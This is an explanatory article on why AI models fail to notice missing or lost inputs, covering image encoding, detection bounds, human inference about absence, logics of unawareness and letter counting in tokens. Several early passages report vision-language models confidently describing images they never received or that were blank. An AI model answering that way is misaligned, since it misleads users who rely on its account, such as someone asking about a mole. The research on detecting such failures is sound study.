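# Why AI models fail to notice inputs they cannot perceive

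## Four ways an input can go unperceived

A perceptual gap is a feature of the world or of the input that should affect an AI system's answers but cannot or does not. The system often answers as if nothing were missing. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous, but the photo fails to upload. The chatbot should ask for the photo again, but it may instead describe a lesion and suggest melanoma, in the tone it would use for a real picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for an answer that describes an image the model never received, with no sign of doubt. The leading models of late 2025 produced mirages for more than 60% of questions asked without their image, on average. The nearest human counterpart is anosognosia, unawareness of one's own deficit after brain damage.

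Sometimes a photo never reaches the model. In other cases, the photo arrives but a detail is lost during processing, or the detail is preserved but doesn't affect the answer. Whether anything inside the system could reveal the problem depends largely on where the information was lost between input and answer.

### From input to answer

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. One might receive a phone photo of a road junction and the question "What colour is the traffic light?" The model has to convert both into rows of numbers before its main part can process them.

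A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The model receives only these numbers, not the spelling. It uses each number to look up a row of values called the token's embedding. In Gemma 4, a family of openly released models, the list has 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The largest Gemma 4 model's lookup table holds 1.41 billion values, or about 5,400 per token.

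The photo passes through an encoder, the part of a system that turns raw input into the numbers the rest works on. Gemma 4 first shrinks the photo to fit a size limit. At the highest setting, it reduces a 12-megapixel photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,824 by 1,344, about a fifth of the original pixels. The encoder, a neural network with 550 million parameters in most of the larger models, divides the resized photo into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a row of numbers for each. It then pools every block of three by three squares into a single row, which leaves 1,064 rows, each covering 48 by 48 pixels. Engineers call these rows visual tokens, although, unlike text tokens, they don't come from a numbered list. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate vision network and does the same job with a single matrix multiplication.

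In the standard design, which *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) outlines, a learned projection then maps the encoder's output into the space of the text embeddings, so that the language model can process the picture and words as one sequence. The visual tokens usually come before the question. Each layer recomputes every row from that row and the rows before it. Researchers call these intermediate values the model's internal activations, or its internal state. After the last layer, the model assigns a score to every entry in its token list, and a selection rule picks one, such as "red". The system then appends that token to the sequence and runs the computation again for the next one.

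An error in the final answer could therefore have started at any of several stages. To find out which, *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes changing one stage, rerunning everything after it, and checking whether the error rate changes. If it does, the system is sensitive to that stage, though that stage may not be the only cause.

### The four kinds of gap

With *absent input*, the information never reaches the system. The failed upload is the standard example, and Asadi and colleagues add others: a user forgets the attachment, a program leaves the image out of its request, or one AI agent drops it when handing a task to another. The model's internal state does differ from the normal case. Without the photo of the junction, 1,064 rows are missing from the front of the sequence, which changes every later activation. But the activations are the same as they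 would be if the user had never attached a photo, so they carry no record of a failed upload. This hardly matters for a proper reply, since "I don't see a photo" is correct either way. However, standard training never rewards a model for declining, because the data contain no absent or mismatched images, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*.

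*Merged inputs* arise when the encoder gives different inputs the same or nearly the same code. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to the Claude models, contains several examples. Claude receives only the first frame of an animation, so two animations with the same first frame look identical to it. It receives none of a photo's metadata, such as the date or place of capture. A large screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is scaled down to 2,576 by 1,449 on recent models and to 1,456 by 819 on older ones, so fine print that differed between two screenshots can become the same grey blur.

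When the encoder gives two pictures identical codes, every later activation is also identical, given the same question. Any warning therefore has to come from an earlier stage, where the pictures still differ. Anthropic offers one such warning, a setting that rejects an oversized picture with an error message instead of shrinking it. When the codes are only nearly identical, a small difference remains, and only experiments can show whether the rest of the model can use it.

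*Recoded input* is information that survives in a form the model must learn to unpack. The letters inside tokens are the familiar example. Except in special cases, such as tokenisers that normalise the text first, tokens decode back to exactly the text that went in, and changing a letter changes both the tokens and the model's internal state. The usual explanation of why models miscount letters, that tokens hide or destroy the spelling, is therefore mistaken. Boman notes that the number of times a letter occurs in a string is the sum of its occurrences in the tokens. If a tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the r count is one plus two, and a finite table of letter counts per token would be enough to get every such sum right.

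Models also learn a good deal about spelling without receiving the letters as input. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact from a model's internal values, to tell from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a particular letter. On GPT-J, an older open model, the probe was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This knowledge is partial, and it was weaker in the smaller models they tested, but it shows that tokenization doesn't remove all information about spelling.

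In the case of *unused input*, the model encodes the information and a probe can read it out, but it does not affect the answer. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "green" when shown a red traffic light, even though a probe can distinguish red lights from green ones using the model's activations. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that unused evidence accounts for 84.4% of one small open model's errors and 70.0% of another's on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects. It is unclear how far these estimates apply to larger models or harder questions.

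These failures can all produce the same answer. A model that answers "green" may have received no photo, a photo so reduced that red and green lights were encoded identically, or a good encoding that it then didn't use. Each failure needs a different fix. If the photo is missing, the model should ask for it. If the encoding is too coarse, the model needs a better encoder or a larger picture. If the encoding was good but went unused, the fix is to change how the language model uses the information it already has.

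A gap in what a model perceives is structural, in the strict sense, only if nothing downstream of the encoder could reveal it, however the developers trained the model. Of the four kinds of gap, only exactly merged inputs meet that standard. Tokenised letters don't, because the model could recover the spelling. A missing image is a mixed case because the model could detect that the image is absent but couldn't recover its content. Disregarded evidence is the least structural of the four, since the model's activations already contain the relevant fact.

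### Three questions about an error signal

An error signal is any internal state that differs when a gap is present and that the system could use to report the gap. One can ask separately whether such a signal exists, whether anyone or anything can read it out, and whether it changes the answer. People discussing what a model "knows" about its own input tend to conflate these questions and take a yes to one as a yes to the next.

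Logic alone can sometimes establish whether a signal exists. If two inputs have identical codes, nothing in those codes can distinguish them, but a sequence without its visual tokens must differ from one that has them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, a widely used safeguard, depend on such differences. They score how unlike the training data an input is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, so that a system does not treat unfamiliar input as routine. However, a detector that works from the encoder's output can react only to differences that survive the encoding.

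Researchers usually use probes to read a signal out of a model. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, ran 1,000 questions about pictures through nine open models twice, once with the real photo and once with an all-black image of the same size. A probe on the activations distinguished the two conditions with at least 99% accuracy at its best layer in every model, and in eight of the nine its accuracy was close to 99% or higher from the first layer on. The result shows that models register blank pictures, but it applies to the failed upload only by analogy, because a black image still supplies visual tokens and an absent one does not.

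Probe results can mislead in both directions. A probe may succeed by using an incidental cue, which is why *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how models compare several images, says that probe accuracy must be judged against control tasks. In a simple control task, researchers train the same classifier on random labels and check how well it can learn them. A probe may also fail because it is applied to the wrong part of the model. Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for a sign that a model's answer to a question with a picture would have been much the same without the picture. They found no such sign in the vision encoder or the projection, but they did find one in the activations of the language model that comes after. That makes sense, because the encoder processes only the picture, and the model starts relying on guesswork later.

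Even a clean readout does not show that the model uses the signal. A probe is a separate tool that researchers fit to labelled examples, and the model may never have learned to use the same activations. Hong and Quan show with probes that the blank frame registers, but they do not claim that the signal affects the reply. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to alter the signal and see whether the answer changes.

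A gap can also shift a model's output probabilities without stopping it from answering as if nothing were missing. Hong and Quan measured how a black frame changed the probabilities that each model assigned to possible wordings, and then looked at what the model wrote. In 28.1% of the 9,000 pairs of model and question, the black frame made statements such as "The image is completely black" clearly more probable and also shifted the probabilities of the reply, but the model still gave an ordinary answer about the contents of the picture. In 47.8%, the model refused or reported that the frame was blank. In most of the rest, the blank registered but the reply's probabilities barely moved. Models differed widely. Qwen3-VL-32B invented an answer for 1.1% of the black frames and Molmo2-4B for 99.4%, although a probe could separate black frames from photos almost perfectly inside both.

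## Why lost information cannot be detected from what remains

In the experiments with black frames, a probe detected the signal even in models that went on to describe a picture. When inputs are merged exactly, however, there is no signal for a probe to detect, which can be proved in a few lines.

### Identical codes

An encoder f turns an input x, such as a photo, into the code f(x) that the rest of the system receives. A detector d is any rule that takes a code and either raises an alarm or does not. If two photos, x and x′, differ in a way that matters but f(x) = f(x′), then d(f(x)) = d(f(x′)), because a function always returns the same value for the same argument. If the detector involves chance, it has the same probability of raising an alarm for both photos. This is true of any detector, from a threshold on a single number to a neural network with a trillion parameters and unlimited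 training data.

Engineers judge a detector by two rates. The hit rate is the share of inputs with the gap that trigger the detector, and the false-alarm rate is the share of inputs without the gap that do. If inputs with the gap produce each code as often as inputs without it, the two rates are equal, and making the detector more sensitive raises both equally.

### Codes that differ a little

The argument extends to the many encoders that leave some trace of the gap in their codes. Let P be the distribution of codes for inputs without the gap and Q the distribution for inputs with it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) defines the total variation distance between P and Q as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of codes. The distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap.

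Every detector has some set of codes, A, that sets off its alarm. Its hit rate is Q(A) and its false-alarm rate is P(A), which gives the bound directly:

hit rate − false-alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

An encoder might have only three codes: dark, medium and bright. Inputs without the gap produce them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and inputs with the gap with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The distance between these distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. An alarm that fires only on "dark" has a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and no alarm can exceed that margin of ten percentage points. *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2026) includes a short proof that some detector always reaches this bound. One such detector fires on every code that is more probable with the gap than without it.

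The total variation distance (TV) also sets the lowest possible error rate. If half of all inputs have the gap, even the best detector is wrong in (1 − TV)/2 of cases, according to a formula in *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018). At a distance of 0.1, that is 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Conversely, the 99% accuracy of Hong and Quan's probes implies a distance of roughly 0.98 or more between the activations for black frames and those for real photos.

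The bound is too loose when false alarms must be rare. At a distance of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it allows a hit rate of 10.1%, which would make a useful detector. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) calculates the best achievable hit rate in one such setting, where an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. At the same false-alarm rate, it was only 0.22% to 0.24%. A tighter bound, based on a different measure of distance, limited the hit rate to about 0.9%.

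Even reaching the true ceiling requires knowing both distributions, P and Q. Someone who has only examples of normal inputs can estimate P but must guess Q, and so may set the alarm to fire on the wrong codes.

More processing doesn't help either. If g is any further computation on the codes, then

TV(g(P), g(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

where g(P) and g(Q) are the distributions of its outputs. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality, and it follows from the definition of the distance. Any set of outputs of g corresponds to a set of codes, namely those that g maps into it. A detector that works from the outputs therefore draws a line that a detector working from the codes could have drawn already. The same is true if g involves chance.

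The inequality limits how much information later layers can contain about the gap, but not how easily a probe can read it. A simple probe may fail on the encoder's output and succeed ten layers later because the layers in between have separated out the relevant feature. The information may also have come from another source, such as the user's question, which the language model receives but the vision encoder does not. Out-of-distribution detectors that read an encoder's features have no such extra source, so they miss unfamiliar inputs when the encoder maps them to the same features as familiar ones, which is called feature collapse.

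### A greyscale camera and 1,000 apples

Suppose a greyscale camera watches a sorting line carrying 100 green apples and 900 red ones, and the grower wants an alarm for the green ones. The green and red apples are equally bright and have the same range of shapes and sizes, so their codes have the same distribution. An alarm that fires on 5% of the codes will on average pick out 5 green apples and 45 red ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 10%, the same as the proportion of green apples on the line. If the alarm fires on half of the codes, it picks out 50 green apples and 450 red ones, and its precision is still 10%. A sharper greyscale image or better software would not change this.

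In practice the green apples might be slightly darker. If the distance between the two distributions of codes is 0.1, an alarm that fires on 5% of the red apples could catch at most 15% of the green ones. Among 900 red and 100 green apples, it would flag 45 red and at most 15 green, a precision of at most 25%. Because the alarm is responding to brightness, the grower would be wrong to conclude that the camera can partly see colour, and the alarm could fail completely on the next variety of apple.

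A second sensor fires on 80% of green apples and 5% of red ones. Among 100 green apples and 900 red ones, it picks out 80 green and 45 red, so its precision is 80/125, or 64%. Odds give the same result. Before any alarm, the odds that an apple is green are 1 to 9. The sensor is 16 times as likely to fire on a green apple as on a red one, so its alarm raises the odds to 16 to 9. An alarm from the camera leaves the odds at 1 to 9, because the camera is equally likely to fire on either color.

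The difference also shows in the apples that pass without an alarm. The second sensor passes 875 apples, of which 20 are green, so the chance that an apple is green falls from 10% to 2.3% once it passes. The camera's alarm, set to fire on 5% of codes, passes 950 apples, of which 95 are green, so the chance stays at 10%.

### What silence is worth

To conclude from a silent detector that nothing is there, a system needs an estimate of how often the detector would have fired if something had been there. Let π be the probability of presence before the reading, h the hit rate and a the false-alarm rate. After silence,

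probability of presence = π(1 − h) / [π(1 − h) + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

With π at 0.5, no false alarms and a hit rate of 0.95, the probability that the room is occupied when the sensor is silent is 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. If the sensor is dead, its hit rate is 0 and the probability stays at 50%. A system that still assumes a hit rate of 0.95 will report 5% instead. It cannot correct this mistake from the silence alone, because a dead sensor in an occupied room gives the same reading as a working sensor in an empty one.

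People depend on such estimates too, according to the psychologist Matan Mazor. In *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (2025), he describes a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a powerful smell. The shopper smells nothing, begins to conclude that the shop has none, and then wonders whether something is wrong with their nose, so they sniff a mandarin. The mandarin gives them no information about the shop's stock, but it shows that their nose works, so they become more confident that there are no durians. The check is less reliable the more the two smells differ, since a nose could detect mandarins and miss durians.

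Mazor calls the knowledge that the shopper relies on a mental self-model, a simplified representation of one's own perception, attention and memory. It need not be conscious. The high-threshold model of detection, one of the formal models Mazor discusses, shows why an observer needs one. An observer detects a faint stimulus with probability d and otherwise guesses "yes" with probability g. The hit rate is then d + (1 − d)g and the false-alarm rate is g. The two rates differ by d(1 − g), so they are equal when d is zero, as they are for the camera. When there is no stimulus, accuracy depends only on g, and the observer can choose a good value for g only by having some idea of d. Psychologists now mostly prefer models with graded evidence, but those also require the observer to set a threshold that depends on their own sensitivity.

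Experiments on human perception fit this account. People asked whether a faint pattern is present are slower and less confident when they answer "absent" than when they answer "present", even when they are right. The difference in confidence shrinks or reverses when experimenters make the pattern hard to see by distracting people instead of degrading the image. Mazor suggests this is likely because people can tell when their attention has lapsed but not when information was lost earlier in perception.

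Evidence from memory comes closer to showing cause and effect. In experiments by Strack and colleagues that Mazor reviews, one group came to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and another the opposite. Later, each group was more inclined to judge a word "new" if it was the kind they thought memorable. They seem to have reasoned that they would have remembered the word if they had seen it before.

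The self-model can also be wrong. A backwards N stands out at once among ordinary Ns, so a glance is enough to tell that there isn't one. Yet people search the whole display before they answer "absent", apparently because they underestimate how easily they would spot it. This only slows them down. Overestimating one's sensitivity is worse, because it leads to false confidence that something is absent when one has merely failed to detect it.

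Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that a self-model is necessary. The philosopher Anna Farennikova argues that people perceive absence directly, as when someone returns to a café table and sees at once that their laptop has gone. On this view, the experience is a mismatch between what the person expected to see and what they see. Mazor replies with a variation in which a waiter blocks part of the table. The mismatch remains, but the person would not conclude that the laptop was missing, because they know they might not be able to see it.

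People might instead learn by trial and error when to stop looking, with no model of themselves. Mazor and Fleming tested this by examining the first trial of a search task, before anyone could have learned from it. People looking for a red dot among blue dots answered "absent" quickly however many dots there were, whereas in a harder search they took longer as the display grew. They must have already had some expectation about their own perception. Brains might in principle avoid the problem by having neurons that respond to absence, but *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of metacognition in visual perception, points out that far more things are absent than present at any moment, and that the senses represent absence only as a default.

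### Unawareness in logic

In a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story, a dog would bark at a human intruder and a cat would howl at an intruding dog. One night neither makes a sound. Holmes concludes that there was no intruder. Watson rules nothing out, because it has not occurred to him that the animals would have reacted. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) used this story in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* to ask whether the usual mathematics of knowledge can describe someone like Watson. Watson's problem is unawareness, which Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

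In the standard model of knowledge, an agent knows something if it is true in every state the agent cannot rule out, where a state is a complete description of how the world might be. An encoder gives some states the same code, as the greyscale camera does for a state where an apple is red and one where it is green. An ideal reasoner who received the camera's codes would not know the apple's colour, but would know that it didn't know, a property logicians call negative introspection. Merged codes alone therefore make the reasoner uncertain about colour. To be unaware of colour, it would have to lack the concept.

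The first formal treatment of awareness came from computer science. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985; fuller version 1988) required an agent to be aware of a concept before it could have beliefs about it. The model gives each agent, in each state, a list of the sentences it is aware of. The agent implicitly knows whatever is true in all the states it considers possible, but explicitly knows only the sentences among these that are on its list. The model assumes very little about awareness, since the modeller can put any sentences on the list. Its weak point is implicit knowledge, which *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) compares to Isaac Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it.

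Economists tried to define awareness through knowledge alone, without the list. Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, restate their 1994 definition, under which an agent is unaware of a fact if it neither knows the fact nor knows that it does not know it. They also assumed symmetry, meaning that anyone aware of "it rains" is aware of "it does not rain". In a standard logic of knowledge, these assumptions together make the agent aware of everything. Modica and Rustichini traced the problem to unlimited deduction. A perfect logician can infer "it rains or the firm will be sued" from "it rains", and so becomes aware of a lawsuit without having been aware of it before. Their 1999 system lets the agent reason perfectly, but only with facts it is already aware of.

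Dekel and colleagues showed that the difficulty goes deeper than one definition. Write K(E) for the set of states in which the agent knows event E, U(E) for those in which it is unaware of E, S for the set of all states, and ¬ for "not". They made three assumptions about unawareness:

- Plausibility: an agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event, so K(U(E)) is empty.
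- AU introspection: an agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Add necessitation, the assumption that the agent knows whatever is true in every state, so that K(S) = S. The proof is then a single chain:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

The first step uses AU introspection and the second uses plausibility. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so its complement is S. By necessitation, the agent knows S in every state, so there is no state in which the agent is unaware of anything. Replacing necessitation with monotonicity, the assumption that an agent who knows E also knows whatever E implies, is little better, because an agent unaware of one thing then knows nothing at all.

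Dekel and colleagues attribute the result to two features of the standard model. First, every sentence is either true or false in every state, even in the states as the agent imagines them. Second, whether the agent knows a sentence depends only on the set of states in which it is true, not on how it is worded. Fagin and Halpern's model avoids the result because it drops the second feature. In their model, two sentences can be true in exactly the same states while only one is on the agent's list.

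Fritz and Lederman (2016) object in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* that the proof requires the three assumptions to hold in every state, including states that exist in the model only to describe what the agent considers possible. They construct a three-state model in which the assumptions hold in the state that represents reality, and the agent knows every tautology but is still unaware of something.

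Fritz and Lederman then give their own impossibility result, which needs its assumptions to hold only in the real state. If anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of each part, then in a standard model an agent aware of even one event is aware of every event. Being aware of something can mean attending to it, having the concepts to think of it, or being able to process it, and they argue that the assumption about "and" fails for some of these meanings. Before Holmes mentioned the silent dog, the police inspector in the original story had the concepts to think of it but wasn't attending to it. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) proposes a different definition of knowledge that leaves room for unawareness in a standard model.

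An agent can still know that it is unaware of something. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of treatments the doctor has never thought of, but cannot name one. Halpern and Rêgo express this by adding "there exists" to Fagin and Halpern's language, so that an agent can know that there is a sentence it is unaware of without knowing this about any particular sentence.

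Under the usual assumptions about knowledge and awareness, Halpern and Rêgo's first logic of unawareness had the odd consequence that an agent could not be uncertain about whether it was aware of everything. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) solved this by giving each possible world its own language. The agent can then consider two worlds possible, one in which it is aware of everything and one in which it is not.

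### What the argument leaves open

The proof about identical codes applies to a detector that receives only the code, so information from outside the code can still help. If a delivery note lists 60% of the apples in a crate as green, a grower should expect that proportion, even though the camera's codes are the same as before. With a chatbot, the program that handles uploads may have a record that the user attached a photo, even if the model never received the photo.

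A second channel helps if it preserves what the first one loses, and most practical external checks are based on this idea. Another greyscale camera would not help the grower, however good its lens, because it would also lose colour.

An agent that can act may be able to change how its inputs are encoded. Under red light, for example, red apples reflect more light than green ones and look brighter, so the same greyscale camera can tell them apart. The code becomes f(x, a), where x is the input and a is the action, and two inputs that produce the same code under one action may produce different codes under another. The shopper's use of the mandarin is a different kind of action, because it tests the sensor on something known to be present.

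Finally, a system can have correct information about its own design. The grower cannot work out from the greyscale codes which apples are green, but can learn from a camera label that reads "no colour" that a silent alarm means nothing. Likewise, a developer could tell Claude in its instructions that it receives only the first frame of an animation. If a user then asked how an animation ends, Claude could reply that it cannot see the ending. It would have to give that answer for every animation, including those in which nothing moves after the first frame.

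## Letters inside tokens

A simple program could recover every letter from a sequence of tokens, but a language model has to learn which letters each token stands for. Models learn this only partly, which is one reason they became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

### From letters to numbers

Most language models use a method called byte-pair encoding to determine which chunks of text become tokens. The method, described in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), starts with a sample of text split into bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte. The method counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again, treating the new token as a unit. Each round adds one token to the list of tokens, until the list reaches the size the developers chose.

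Suppose the sample contains "raw" five times, "straw" three times and "saw" twice. The pair a-w occurs ten times, r-a eight times and no other pair more than three times, so the first merge creates the token "aw". The most frequent pair is now r followed by "aw", which occurs eight times, so the second merge creates "raw". To split a new word, the tokeniser starts from single bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "claws" becomes c, l, aw, s, and "draw" becomes d, raw.

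GPT-4's tokeniser, which OpenAI published under the name cl100k_base, went through about 100,000 such merges. When no space comes before "strawberry", it splits the word into three tokens:

| Token | Number the model receives | Letters | r's |
|---|---|---|---|
| str | 496 | 3 | 1 |
| aw | 675 | 2 | 0 |
| berry | 15717 | 5 | 2 |

Nothing about the number 15717 suggests a b or an r. But the r's in the word are the sum of the last column, and Boman proves that this always works. Write κ(z) for the text that a token z stands for, and #ₐ for the number of times the letter a occurs in a text. If joining the texts of the individual tokens gives the whole string, then

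#ₐ(κ(z₁ … zₙ)) = #ₐ(κ(z₁)) + … + #ₐ(κ(zₙ))

Every occurrence of the letter lies inside exactly one token, so adding up the letter's counts from all the tokens includes each occurrence once. This holds for ASCII's unaccented letters, digits and symbols, which take one byte each. A character such as "é" takes two bytes, which may end up in different tokens.

To count letters exactly, a model needs a lookup table of how many times each letter appears in each token. For the 26 letters and Gemma 4's 262,144 tokens, this table would have 6.8 million entries, about half a percent of the number of values in the largest Gemma 4 model's embedding table. A model therefore has room for exact counts, but training is not guaranteed to produce them.

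Locating a letter takes more information than counting it. The last r of "strawberry" is the ninth letter of the word, because the tokens "str" and "aw" contain five letters and the r is the fourth letter of "berry". To work this out, a model needs the length of every earlier token and the order of the letters inside the token that contains the r, neither of which it needs for counting.

### Text processing that does lose letters

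Some older systems destroyed information at this stage. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, mention that the main weakness of systems with a fixed list of whole words was that they had no natural way to handle a word outside the list. These systems commonly replaced every such word with the same "unknown" token. If neither drug was on the list, "The nurse gave him heparin" and "The nurse gave him warfarin" reached the model as the same sequence. Byte-pair encoding avoids this because it can always fall back on single bytes.

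Lower-casing also makes some different inputs identical. The "uncased" version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, converts all text to lower case before splitting it. "It will cost US jobs" and "It will cost us jobs" then become the same sentence, so training cannot teach the model which one the user typed.

The unknown token marks where a word is missing, so a model could learn to answer that it did not receive the name of the drug. Lower-casing turns "US" into "us" and leaves no sign in the input that the letters were capitals, although context may still favour one reading.

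### How models learn to spell

A model that receives only token numbers has to learn spelling indirectly, from the contexts in which tokens appear. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, measured how much spelling information the embeddings contain. They trained a small network on 32,000 tokens to spell each one from its embedding alone, then tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of the new tokens perfectly using embeddings from RoBERTa-Large and 32.9% using those from GPT-2 Medium, both English models. With random numbers in place of the embeddings, it spelled none.

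Part of that success came from related words, since a network that has learned to spell "dog" can easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed close relatives of the test words from the training set, the scores fell to between 16.5% and 18.2%. They also initialized a model with embeddings that already contained the spellings. After the first 1,000 training steps, it was no better at predicting missing words than a model without that spelling information. Predicting ordinary text seems to require only limited knowledge of spelling, which a model can learn on its own.

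Kaushal and Mahowald asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter at all. Their probe scored 93.7 out of 100 on GPT-J's embeddings, where chance is about 50. They then investigated how the embeddings came to contain this information.

One source is grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens behave like adverbs can guess that they contain a y. This accounts for only a small part of the result, because a probe given grammatical categories instead of embeddings scored between 52 and 61.

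Another source is inconsistent tokenization. GPT-J's tokenizer turns "dictionary" into a single token after a space but into "d" and "ictionary" without one. The plural without a space becomes "d", "iction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word, counting all its forms and misspellings, is split in more than 200 different ways in a large sample of web text. These sequences occur in similar contexts, and the simplest way for a model to relate them is to learn which letters they share. To test the idea, they trained simple word embeddings on text in which they had randomly re-split some of the words. Re-splitting 5% of words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but re-splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3. The effect was small, and they did not test it on a full language model.

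Identifying which letters a token contains is different from identifying their order. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) examined letter order in four models of about seven billion parameters. Given three examples of the task, LLaMA3-8B spelled out 94.4% of single tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B only 58.9%. Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to identify each of a token's first five letters from its embedding. In three of the models, the probe identified the first letter correctly more than 80% of the time. Probe accuracy fell with each later position, and the gap between it and the model's spelling accuracy widened.

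The rest of the spelling appears in later layers. When Hiraoka and Inui applied the same kind of probe to each layer while the model was spelling a token, accuracy dipped in the intermediate layers and then rose sharply, about halfway through LLaMA3-8B and later in Gemma-7B. In the final layers, the probe may be detecting either a stored spelling or the letter the model is about to write, since those layers are already preparing that letter as output. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the last layers may act like a character-level language model.

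On either reading, the model produces the letters one at a time as it spells. This helps explain why models in earlier work spelled words correctly but failed to name the letter at a given position. To answer a question such as "How many r's?" in a single step, a model needs all the letters at once.

### Are tokens to blame for the errors?

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven models on questions generated from strings of 4 to 10 characters, and GPT-4o did best. The models had to answer with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first.

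| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How many times does a letter occur? | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does a letter first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does it last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Tokens do not appear to be the main cause of counting errors. If they were, accuracy should depend on how the tokeniser splits a word, but for GPT-4o the correlation between a correct count and the number of tokens was only 0.01. The correlation with the true number of occurrences was −0.34, so the model miscounted more often when the letter occurred more often. Most models tended to undercount.

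When the task was to locate a letter, by contrast, GPT-4o's accuracy depended most on the length of the token containing the letter, and was lower for longer tokens (correlations of about −0.25). In weaker models, the letter's position in the word often mattered more. The GPT-4o result fits the probe results, which showed that embeddings contain less information about the order of letters inside a token than about other parts of its spelling.

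Correlations don't establish the cause, but Zheng and colleagues ran a more direct test. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the same words once in the usual tokens and once with a separate token for every letter, and asked how often the most common letter occurred. Accuracy rose from 66.5% with the usual tokens to 73.5% with separate letters. Multi-letter tokens therefore accounted for about a fifth of the errors, but the model still miscounted more than a quarter of the words with separate letters. It had never trained on such input, so a model trained on single letters might do better. Even so, much of the difficulty seems to lie in counting.

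For other tasks, the form of the input matters more. Llama's tokeniser groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Zheng and colleagues grouped the same digits from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000, and accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the errors to tokens. It tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and asked, among other things, how many characters a string contains. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for those of six or more. For example, Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model received "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared", and answered that it has 11 letters instead of 10. But words with many tokens are usually long, so this decline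 doesn't separate the effect of tokens from the effect of length.

Their comparison of English words with random strings of the same length is a cleaner test. Random strings break into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English words, so the models have fewer letters to recover from each token. Across all their tasks, performance on the two kinds of text differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and in 23 of those the models did better on the random strings. If unfamiliarity were the problem, the models would have done worse on the random strings. Long tokens therefore seem to hurt performance, though in most of the comparisons the difference was too small to detect.

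### Spelling the word out first

Models can spell better than they can count, so an obvious remedy is to have them write out the letters. Each letter then becomes a separate token that the model can read. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect on practical tasks, such as masking digits in card numbers or reading a game board drawn in text characters. It compared models that answer directly with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first.

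In one task, models had to work out the final text from a log of keystrokes that included backspaces. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which answer directly, got none right. GPT-5 got 100% and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 94%. In another task, hiding sensitive digits in realistic messages, GPT-4 succeeded in 59% of cases and GPT-5 in 98%. GPT-5 is newer and differs from GPT-4 in other ways too, but DeepSeek-R1's transcripts show it breaking tokens into single characters and working through them.

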